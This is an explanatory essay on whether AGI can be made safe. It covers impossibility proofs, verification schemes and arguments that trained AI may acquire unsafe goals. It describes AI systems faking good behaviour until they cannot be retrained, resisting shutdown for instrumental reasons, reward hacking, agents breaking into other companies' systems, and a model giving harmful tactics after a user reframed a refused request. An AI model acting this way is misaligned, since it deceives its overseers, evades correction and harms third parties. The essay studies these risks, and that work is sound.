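# Can artificial general intelligence be made safe, or is it too dangerous to build? The argument and the comparison with nuclear proliferation

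## What the argument against building AGI says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several of the world's largest technology companies are openly trying to build both. Some researchers argue that these companies should stop, because nobody knows how to make such systems safe and a failure could end in human extinction. These critics often compare AI with nuclear weapons, and some add that AI is the harder problem because many more people could build it. By September 2026, there were bills in the United States and the United Kingdom to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

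### What the critics do not want built

Writers disagree about where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches or beats top human experts at essentially every cognitive task, which no single person can do. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines AGI as human-level ability across all cognitive domains and is aimed mainly at superintelligence. It would also stop development short of AGI, because a system able to do AI research might help produce a superintelligence within months or a few years. Most of the argument therefore concerns superintelligence,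 with AGI largely the step before it, so a reader could accept the case against superintelligence and still want AGI.

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. The model uses them in arithmetic that turns an input, such as text, into an output. Developers choose a task and a way to score it. A language model's first task is to predict the next fragment of text, over trillions of words. A training program measures how far off each prediction was, works out which small changes to the weights would have improved it, makes those changes and repeats. Later rounds score the model on whether people liked its answers or whether it completed a job. Aguirre puts the compute (total calculation) for leading models of early 2025 at $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Everyone on Earth, doing one calculation every five seconds without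 a break, would need around a billion years to do that many.

Engineers write the procedure for scoring and adjusting a model, but not the model's behaviour, which emerges in its weights. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Kraus (2025) contrasts this with ordinary software, whose logic an engineer can read line by line, whereas nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and see what they will do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can sometimes find a feature in the weights that goes with a certain input and switch it on, but nobody can set a particular goal by hand. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and it also acquired skills its trainers had neither intended nor predicted. Aguirre allows that someone could, in principle, build AI with guaranteed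 limits on its behaviour, but companies don't currently build it that way.

By December 2026 these models work as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer by themselves, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI reached the hacking ability of a nation state in March 2026, with Anthropic's model Mythos. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) recounts that in August OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework, in one of its models. Superintelligence does not exist yet. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for it at perhaps early 2028, though many forecasters would say later.

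### Three meanings of "safe"

A good deal of the quarrel over whether AGI can be safe comes from people using the word differently.

Guaranteed safety means having a proof that a system will never cause a specified harm. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) holds superintelligence to this standard. He concludes that "Safer AI" is the best anyone can hope for, and he thinks partial safety does not count as safety when extinction is possible.

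A risk is acceptable if the probability of catastrophe is below a limit fixed in advance. Scher and colleagues apply this standard when they call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take stringent measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and threaten far fewer lives.

Another question is whether building AGI is safer than not building it. Holding back could mean that cures come late or never, or that somebody less careful goes ahead. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and open some paths to authoritarian power, but they think racing is worse. By their account, Elon Musk reasoned the other way and joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

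Suppose testers could show that a system had a one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. It would fail a requirement of guaranteed safety and a risk limit of one in a million, but it would meet a limit of one in a thousand. If building it would also stop a rival from building a system with a one in a hundred chance of the same catastrophe, building it would be safer than abstaining. So even a flawless proof that nobody can guarantee safety does not show whether the risk is small enough to accept.

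### The argument in four premises

The case against building AGI comes down to this:

1. Nobody can make AGI safe, or nobody can do it in time.
2. A failure would be catastrophic and irreversible.
3. The ability to build AGI will spread.
4. Refraining is possible.

Therefore nobody should build it.

Critics rarely lay out the argument in exactly this form. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) has five steps: AI will not stop at human level, superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, wrong goals would be lethal, and a sufficiently aggressive policy could avert all this. The first three steps support premise 1, and the last two correspond to premises 2 and 4. The list omits spread, although MIRI relies heavily on it elsewhere. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement that usually goes unstated, namely that the benefits of AGI do not outweigh the danger.

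In premise 2, "irreversible" matters more than "catastrophic". Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented disasters from AI used as a tool, such as engineered pandemics or wars. But if a system permanently disempowered people, nobody could correct the mistake. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), an overview of the rival camps, reports that these critics generally think activating a superintelligence before solving alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend) would be irreversible. Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail and fixing them, but if premise 2 is true, they cannot do this for the failure that matters most. Kraus thinks the premise is less secure than it looks. He argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that a hostile system would have to get past monitoring, secured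 laboratories and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents.

Premise 3 is there because one careful developer is not enough. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is about a superintelligence built by "any company or group, anywhere on the planet". Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next contender arrived. But premise 3 makes premise 4 harder to defend, because each additional party that can build AGI must either agree or be stopped by others. The critics' answer is to act early, while frontier models (the most capable of their time) still need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that governments can find and count.

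The comparison with nuclear weapons is meant to support premises 2, 3 and 4. ControlAI's campaign page *Superintelligent AI* uses it to convey the scale of the disaster, putting the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The parallel for spread is proliferation, in which more states, companies or people gain a dangerous capability. On restraint, Aguirre lists nuclear technology among the things governments have already limited. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of their book's online supplement, that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them on its enemies, because its leaders understand that nobody wins a nuclear war. MIRI's Aaron Scher is more guarded in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, offering the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a sign that states have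 done similar things to some extent, but warning against concluding that a halt to AI would be normal or easy.

The comparison with nuclear weapons does little to support premise 1, because a bomb has no goals and so can't pursue the wrong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare the difficulty of alignment to that of controlling a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction can accelerate faster than its operators can respond and the margin for error may be narrow. They also say that superintelligence would be worse than a nuclear weapon because it could copy itself, improve itself and outthink people. Kraus answers that this is just one more analogy, and that someone could equally say that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives while AI descends from fairly harmless chat assistants. That was a fair answer in December 2025, but it is weaker now because OpenAI's agents broke into other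 companies' systems in July 2026.

### Two senses of "impossible"

Premise 1 has a strong form, that nobody can ever make AGI safe, and a weaker one, that nobody will do so in time. Yudkowsky (2008), in *On Doing the Impossible*, draws a distinction that helps separate them. He writes that people use "impossible" to mean either "Mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms" or "I can't see any way to do that," and that he had always used it in the second sense. Yampolskiy quotes the passage and says he is seeking a proof of impossibility.

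An impossibility proof stands until someone finds an error in it or shows that its axioms don't describe the systems people will really build, whereas the claim that no solution is in sight can go out of date with the next good idea. In his essay, Yudkowsky warns against giving up too early. He writes that problems in a field one doesn't understand tend to look impossible, and that several he had written off came to look merely very hard after a year or two of work. In another passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, Yudkowsky objects that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind, including human ones, some of which are nice.

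Yampolskiy's case for the strong form rests partly on undecidability results, which show that no single procedure can answer certain yes-or-no questions about programs correctly in every case. But he also uses the weaker sense when he complains that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. That would show only that the problem is unsolved, not that it is impossible to solve. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks a podcast interview with him into numbered premises, which also mix the two senses. He argues that permanent control of superintelligence would be a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion, because the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, and no complex software has ever done that. The record of buggy software is good evidence that control is difficult,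 but it doesn't prove that control is impossible.

The perpetual motion comparison is awkward for Yampolskiy, because Yudkowsky had used the same machine in 2008 to make nearly the opposite point, that people can prove no set of gears will run for ever because they understand gears, but nobody understands minds that well. Yampolskiy's result is also narrower than "AGI cannot be made safe" suggests. He deliberately takes the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself, and leaves easier cases for later work. He grants that some kinds of control are likely to be possible in some situations, and that a program for noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

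MIRI makes the weaker kind of claim. It expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", which leaves open the possibility that better methods could make it safe. This condition may make little difference to policy in the short run, since a problem that nobody can solve by 2028 is as dangerous in 2028 as one that nobody can solve at all. But it greatly affects how long a ban should last.

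### Who holds the argument, and who answers it

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that advanced AI can never be fully controlled. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and they want a treaty to shut down all research that could lead to it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who oppose their view, say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that their book comes closer than anything else to a canonical case. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to cap the compute that goes into AI and developers to build controllable tools instead of AGI. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti of ControlAI calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence at once, without waiting for another warning shot.

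One reply is that people can engineer safety. In the step-by-step version Kraus describes, developers use today's models to help make the next generation safer, then repeat the process. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, so success with the first may not carry over to the second. Kraus thinks they have not shown that the difference is so sharp. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living AI scientist, wants researchers to find ways to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people.

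The other reply is that people can govern AI without capping its intelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) proposes restricting how much critical infrastructure AI controls and what knowledge it starts with. Even a superintelligence would then have to wait for human authorisations and slow physical experiments. The paper concedes that these restrictions cannot stop an agent that gets round the safeguards before anyone reacts and acts as soon as it has control. MIRI (2025) is more pessimistic. It judged that even if a single AI project were kept under tight international control and all others were banned, by far the most likely outcome would be that everyone dies. The reason, according to Scher and colleagues, is that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. In September 2026, world leaders at the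 United Nations called for coordination and pacing, which means slowing gains in capability without stopping them. Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement*, welcomed the calls but said that the urgency required practical solutions.

Several critics are asking for a delay, though possibly a very long one. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025 with Bengio among the signatories, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" and only asks for adequate safety measures first. Aguirre would allow more powerful systems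 once the science and institutions to handle them exist. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place until researchers solve the critical problems of alignment, which could take decades. Yampolskiy's reasoning gives no condition for lifting a ban, because a superintelligence that was merely safer would never meet his standard.

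## Mathematical proofs that safety cannot be guaranteed

The strong form of premise 1, that nobody can ever make AGI safe, requires a proof of impossibility. Several researchers have offered such proofs, most of which build on a 1930s theorem about ordinary computer programs. Nobody disputes the theorem, but people disagree about how far it applies to an AI system that somebody might really build.

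### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that counts down from ten stops at zero, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number never stops. The halting problem is to work out, from a program's code and its input, whether the program will ever stop. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

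Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no single procedure can solve this problem for every program. Suppose a programmer had a halting checker that was always right. She could build it into a new program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would halt when given its own code. If the checker's answer is "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop, and if the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops. If she gives Contrary its own code, it does the opposite of the checker's answer, so the checker is wrong. A checker that is always right therefore cannot exist, which means the halting problem is undecidable.

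Turing and Church proved that no single method works on all programs, but people can still solve particular cases. It is easy to see, for example, that the countdown program halts.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, turned this into a theorem about dangerous machines. They imagine a procedure, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and its input D and always reports correctly whether running R on D would harm people. Their proof that no such procedure can exist goes like this:

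1. Take any program T and any input I, and suppose someone wants to know whether T halts on I.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then carries out a fixed action that harms people.
3. T cannot hurt anyone while it is sealed off. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if it reaches the harmful action, and it gets there only if T halts.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T halts, and "harmless" means that T runs for ever.
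5. So Harm would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible.

The proof holds even if the harmful action in HaltHarm is defined precisely, because the only difficulty is determining whether the program will ever reach that action.

The argument also works for behaviour other than harm. If HaltHarm printed a receipt instead of hurting people, the same steps would show that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever print a receipt. More generally, Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that any property of what programs do is undecidable if some programs have it and some lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues give some innocent-looking examples, such as whether a password checker accepts exactly one password. By the same theorem, no procedure can recognise every superintelligent program from its code. The theorem does not apply to properties of the code itself,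 such as the number of lines, which can simply be counted.

The conclusion that superintelligence cannot be contained requires further assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when it would do harm and lets it act the rest of the time. A strategy that blocks the machine in every doubtful case fails this definition, even though it prevents harm. They also assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it can perform a harmful action. These assumptions concern the machine's abilities. HaltHarm is dangerous because it *will* do harm as soon as T halts, whereas a machine able to run any program might never run HaltHarm, or might run it without carrying out the last step.

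They close with a more modest claim than their title makes, that mathematics limits anyone's ability to use one AI to guarantee a "null catastrophic risk" from another. They also point out that smartphone users are confident for all practical purposes that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war, even though they have no proof. They think it is not obvious that anyone could be as relaxed about a superintelligence.

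### Finite machines and finite tests

Turing's proof is about idealised computers with unlimited memory and time, which real computers don't have. A machine with $m$ bits of memory has only $2^m$ possible states. If it runs for more than $2^m$ steps without outside input, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. An inspector could in principle watch it until it stops or repeats a state, so questions about its behaviour are decidable.

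In practice this helps very little. A machine with 300 bits of memory, enough for fewer than 40 characters of text, has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Pérez-Acle (2026) adapted the trick behind Contrary in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* to prove that no shortcut works for every program. Suppose a checker must decide whether a program will do something forbidden within $T$ steps. A hostile program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early, the program still has time to prove it wrong. A checker that is never wrong must therefore spend roughly the whole $T$ steps on some programs, which is as slow as running them.

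Computer scientists call a problem like this intractable, meaning that a method exists but takes impossibly long in the worst case. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, which includes every problem in NP. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) classifies checking one fixed, finite AI system against the worst-case safety rules as PSPACE-hard. Pérez-Acle's problem, with its limit of $T$ steps, is at least as hard as that.

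Neural networks are easier to check in one respect. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, note that a standard network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always halts, and an inspector could establish its behaviour by trying every input. But an input of $L$ bits can take $2^L$ values. Ten characters of ordinary text take up 80 bits, which allows about $10^{24}$ possible inputs, and each extra character multiplies that number by 256. Today's language models accept inputs as long as whole books, so trying every input is impractical.

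So testers can only try a sample of inputs, which can't certify behaviour on the rest. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that goes through the even numbers looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and it was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program passed tests of up to a million steps. A similar program, which opens the safe when it finds a square of a million or more, failed at step 1,001. Testing works well on faults that show up early, but it cannot distinguish a fault that shows up very late from no fault at all.

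### Theorems from 2026

Pérez-Acle's main result is about a gatekeeper who reads programs submitted by an AI agent and decides which ones may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules exactly and can take as long as necessary, but must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. Under these assumptions, the gatekeeper can prove every violation of a rule such as "never open the safe" by recording the moment when the safe opens. But no finite rulebook can certify every program that obeys the rule, because no finite record shows that something will never happen. For the rules "the published report must not depend on a secret" and "every request must eventually get an answer", a rulebook can certify neither all the compliant programs nor all the violations.

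A longer rulebook would still leave some safe programs uncertified. For any rulebook that never makes a mistake, Pérez-Acle constructs a program of about the same length that searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe and the certificate would be wrong, so an accurate rulebook never certifies it. The program therefore searches for ever without opening the safe, which makes it a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify.

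This obstacle comes from programs that someone designed to defeat the checker, and it hardly ever arises by accident. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each one for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but watching for 128 steps missed none. This is only partly reassuring, because the critics worry that a misaligned AI would design programs to defeat the checker. Random programs are a poor guide to what a capable agent would write, and Pérez-Acle doesn't offer them as one.

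Gumbau Mezquita focuses more on AI that rewrites itself. For a fixed system, exhaustive search can check whether a given finite machine satisfies a given safety rule, with the computational demands already described. But he proves that no procedure can decide, for every safety rule, whether the rule would hold on every possible finite machine. For changing systems, he treats self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next, and proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a program and its successor have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). This proof assumes that the modification rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe.

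Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a system known to be safe now will also be safe. That doesn't follow from the theorem as he states it. In his own example of a suitable rule, every safe program becomes unsafe at the next step, so the outcome is predictable. The conclusion does hold for some other rules. If a harmless program's next version is HaltHarm, then predicting whether it stays safe means solving the halting problem. This means that nobody can certify once and for all that an arbitrary self-modifying system will stay safe. As he notes, it doesn't mean that such systems are unsafe.

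A third theorem, unrelated to halting, concerns whether an AI can be fully helpful to well-meaning people without also helping their enemies (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026, *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*). Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user who asked for things to say that would make a coworker unhappy. When the user instead claimed to expect such treatment from a coworker and to want to prepare for it, the model listed tactics that a bully could use just as well.

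In one model, an attacker and a defender play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both have limited computing power, and the attacker has at least as much as the defender. An AI gives advice without being able to tell which of them is asking. Anyone who knows the defender's best strategy only has to solve some linear equations to find the attacker's best strategy. An AI that always gives the defender enough help to play perfectly therefore always gives the attacker enough help to do the same.

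The conflict disappears if the AI can tell the attacker from the defender, because it can then advise the defender in private. Mattsson and colleagues also describe a game where revealing part of the truth helps the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker. Their theorem is a good reason not to expect one model to be both perfectly helpful and perfectly harmless when its users are anonymous. It is relevant to misuse, but not to whether an AI would pursue goals of its own.

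### Checking one system instead of every program

The main reply to the undecidability proofs is that they rule out a checker that works for all programs, while a developer only needs to know whether one chosen system is safe. Nobody can classify some programs, but the developer's system may not be one of them, especially if the developer picked it because it was easy to check.

Some programs are trivially harmless. Pérez-Acle's example has two instructions, which load a number and return it. It can't open a safe or leak a secret, and it always returns an answer. A gatekeeper can easily recognise and approve every program of this form, although there are infinitely many. Yampolskiy's noughts-and-crosses program is a slightly more complex example.

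Formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification, allows more useful programs to pass too. Engineers have used it for train scheduling. The eBPF verifier, which is in daily use, protects the kernel, the core of an operating system, by allowing in only extension programs that it can prove safe. With "proof-carrying code", the supplier of a program must also supply a proof that it is safe. The receiving computer only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

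Such checkers don't contradict Turing, because they are allowed to reject safe programs. The proof about HaltHarm requires Harm to be right in both cases, answering "harmful" when T halts and "harmless" when it doesn't. A cautious checker rejects HaltHarm whatever T is, because the code contains a harmful action. This means it rejects some harmless versions, those where T runs for ever, but it never lets a harmful one through. Writing a program to do the opposite of the checker's verdict also fails, because a rejected program never runs.

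A cautious safety check is less useful the more safe programs it rejects. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Methods that never gave a wrong verdict determined whether a program was safe in 98.2% of cases. But the crudest cautious rule, which approves a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, did worse as programs grew. In separate experiments on tiny machines, it approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states and only 47.3% of those with five.

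The critics can therefore fall back on a different claim, that nothing worth calling AGI would pass a cautious checker. Alfonseca and colleagues take this view, arguing that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change must be able to run any computation and take in the state of the world, and that existing verification techniques cannot cope with that. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more careful, accepting that some restricted systems may be easy to verify and doubting only that a general procedure could certify alignment in open-ended use. It also cites a finding by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that, for AI agents facing attacks that manipulate their context, fixed policies either admit the attacks or block legitimate requests. The worry about usefulness is serious, but it is a prediction about what engineers will manage, and no theorem so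 far shows that every certifiable system must be weak.

### Building only systems that halt

Melo and colleagues argue from Rice's theorem that if nobody can certify an arbitrary AI after it is built, developers should start with a few components and operations they have proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. Developers could build infinitely many systems this way. Several research programmes on provable AI have a similar aim.

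Melo and colleagues first require that the system always halt. A language model on its own can meet this requirement, because each fragment of text takes a fixed amount of arithmetic and the developer can stop the model after a set number of fragments. But an agent that keeps calling the model until a job is finished is not guaranteed to stop. They would therefore add a counter, or an equivalent mechanism inside the model, that forces the whole agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They want that number to be small enough for an exhaustive check to be feasible, and they want few enough final states, about 32, for human specialists to review them one at a time.

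Halting does not make a system aligned, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A program can do something terrible and then halt, and they point out that anyone could alter a halting system so that it is provably misaligned. But halting lets a second program, which they call a judge, inspect each output before it takes effect. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a dummy output that the judge is known to accept. The combined system therefore always satisfies the judge, however inscrutable the network inside it.

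Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that looks at an image and outputs its confidence that the image shows a cat. A final step that forces every result into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees a valid probability, even if nobody understands the network's weights. The guarantee covers little, since the network may still be 99% confident that a dog is a cat. A filter that prevents harm would need a judge that recognises harm in any output, and they regard writing that judge as the main difficulty. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* makes the same objection to training with reward models and written principles, arguing that it only moves the problem into the specification.

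Gumbau Mezquita objects that making every machine halt is not enough, because checking one may still take far too long, and a certificate for one does not carry over to whatever the system turns itself into next. He is right that a certificate covers only the version somebody checked, which is a reason to freeze a system between checks or to refuse any update that arrives without a proof. His theorems rule out neither option, and he acknowledges that practical schemes of this kind exist, though they sacrifice some freedom to self-modify, some speed or some exactness. An AI company in a race may not want to make those sacrifices.

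### From "no guarantee" to "not safe enough"

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, uses undecidability as supporting evidence and adds an argument of his own, using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit* control, the AI stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it ignores the request and stops at a gym because it has decided that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

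He argues that explicit control fails because someone could give the order "Disobey!", which an AI would violate whether it obeyed or disobeyed, and that delegated control isn't control at all. The other two give up some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

The "Disobey!" paradox is weak support for so large a conclusion. It shows that no agent, human or machine, can carry out every order that can be put into words. Yampolskiy has helped to make this point himself. His survey with Mario Brcic, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), sorts several dozen impossibility results by how they work and whether they have been proved. It lists Rice's theorem and the result of Alfonseca and colleagues as proven, but the uncontrollability of AI as proven only "under degenerate conditions". It adds that the same proof applies to people, and even to a person's control over himself, and that the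 other kinds of control need more research.

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that superintelligence is unpredictable. A person who could predict all its decisions would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But safety rarely requires predicting exact decisions. For example, a person can know that the cat network will report a confidence between 0 and 1 without being able to predict the exact value.

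After the proofs, Yampolskiy concludes that anything short of 100% safe is "not a sufficient level of safety" where human existence is at stake. This step matters most for policy, but no theorem supports it. It is a judgement that any chance of extinction above zero is too high. Applied consistently, that standard would rule out every option, because leaving AGI unbuilt carries some risk too, so it can't help anyone choose between building and not building.

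Yampolskiy doesn't keep to this all-or-nothing standard himself. In the same paper he describes a balance between capability and control at which a system could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk", and he ends by urging more safety research because AI becomes safer in proportion to the effort. Both remarks make sense only if safety comes in degrees. His survey with Brcic concludes that complete safety cannot be proved, partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world in which a program runs. It also concludes that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, and Brcic and Yampolskiy then ask "how much is enough?"

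Yampolskiy makes a better argument for his severity when he remarks that every security system eventually fails, and that anyone whose system hasn't failed should "just wait longer". A yearly risk that looks acceptable can make extinction almost certain over a long enough time. If a superintelligence had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, the chance of extinction within a thousand years would be 63%. But this calculation assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If it started at 0.1% and halved every year, the total risk would never reach 0.2%.

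## Why critics expect trained AI to have unsafe goals, and what tests and incidents show

Theorems about undecidable questions limit what anyone can guarantee, but they don't establish how an AI trained by today's methods is likely to behave. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such training to produce a superintelligence with goals its developers never intended, and expect it to kill everyone in pursuit of them. Experiments and real incidents from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence about parts of this prediction.

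### How training could produce the wrong goals

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that training rewards behaviour and that nobody sets a model's goals by hand. If a model develops something like a goal, it will be whatever happened to produce high scores. They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people came to want things like sweet food and sex, which used to help them have descendants, rather than as many descendants as possible. Once people were clever enough, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

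Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on people's preferences, published a long list of disagreements with Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He shares the worry that AI could permanently disempower humanity, but he thinks evolution is a weak analogy for AI training because nobody was steering it. He sees animal breeding as a closer analogy, since breeders choose the traits they want. He guesses that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across today's range of human ability, and that careful breeding might keep working until far beyond that range. This is more reassuring about AGI than about superintelligence, because he is less confident about abilities far above the human range.

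Even a developer who rewards exactly the right behaviour can't tell from that behaviour which goal the model has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The agent had learned to run to the right, where the coin always was, and this earned full reward until researchers moved the coin.

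But the number of goals that fit the training is a poor guide to which one a model will learn. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before it is trained with rewards, so it may acquire human-like intentions more easily than arbitrary ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues cite experiments in which models that learned to write insecure code also began to deceive people and give harmful advice on other subjects. That result is worrying, but it suggests that training shapes something like a whole character, in which case teaching a model a few good behaviours might improve its conduct just as widely.

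Developers can also train the model in situations where the right goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour. This fails if the wrong goal is to get a high score for its own sake. Whatever behaviour the developers reward will also serve that goal, so varying the training can't separate a model that has it from one with the goal they intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it hardly matters which wrong goal a superintelligence has. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paper clips can both achieve more with extra computers and energy, and neither can achieve anything once someone switches it off. People own the computers and control the switch, so they are an obstacle to either goal.

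This reasoning applies best to long-term goals with no natural end. A system whose only goal is to answer the current question within the next minute would gain little from controlling a power station. Critics reply that companies want agents that can persist through long, difficult jobs, and that training on such jobs rewards finding a way past every obstacle. The main disagreement is over whether an AI able to run a laboratory for months could still have only small, short-lived goals.

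Critics also argue that tests might not reveal unsafe goals. A system that understood its situation would have reason to behave well for as long as people could retrain it, whatever its goals. Its good record would then be no guide to what it would do once nobody could stop it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, accepts that developers can't put an AI in a position to take over and see what happens. He proposes first getting it to follow instructions in situations where going rogue couldn't succeed, and making sure that it isn't faking good behaviour there. Researchers would then study how its behaviour carries over to new situations, until they could justifiably trust it to follow instructions in dangerous ones, where those instructions would rule out going rogue. The plan depends on detecting faking. If the AI isn't faking, experiments can help to show how its training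 will generalise as it gains power, but faking would make their results unreliable.

The last step is premise 2, that nobody could correct the first decisive failure. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that they can't learn anything useful beforehand. Researchers can produce small alignment failures on purpose and see which remedies work, and Christiano expects AI to become very useful for this research before it can overpower humanity. But he also thinks nobody will have to solve alignment first, since a company can build AGI that works well enough to sell without knowing whether it is aligned. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder.

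The argument can justify alarm even if its steps are uncertain. If each of its five steps had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before, the conclusion would have a probability of $0.8^5$, or about 33%. That is far below the confidence of Yudkowsky and Soares, but more than three times the 10% risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. Someone can therefore have a good reply to every step and still have reason to be alarmed, unless at least one reply is close to decisive.

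### Selection among machines, and values that keep moving

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI has bad goals, or any goals. They define AGI as machinery that learns and can maintain and reproduce all its own parts without human help, a more demanding definition than skill at intellectual work. Such machinery would affect its surroundings in countless ways that nobody designed. Some of these effects would happen to help the parts that caused them survive or get copied, and those parts would become more common, much as in natural selection. Over time, they argue, this process would reshape the planet to suit the machinery. Computer hardware can work without oxygen and across a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can survive, so conditions that suit it could easily be lethal to people.

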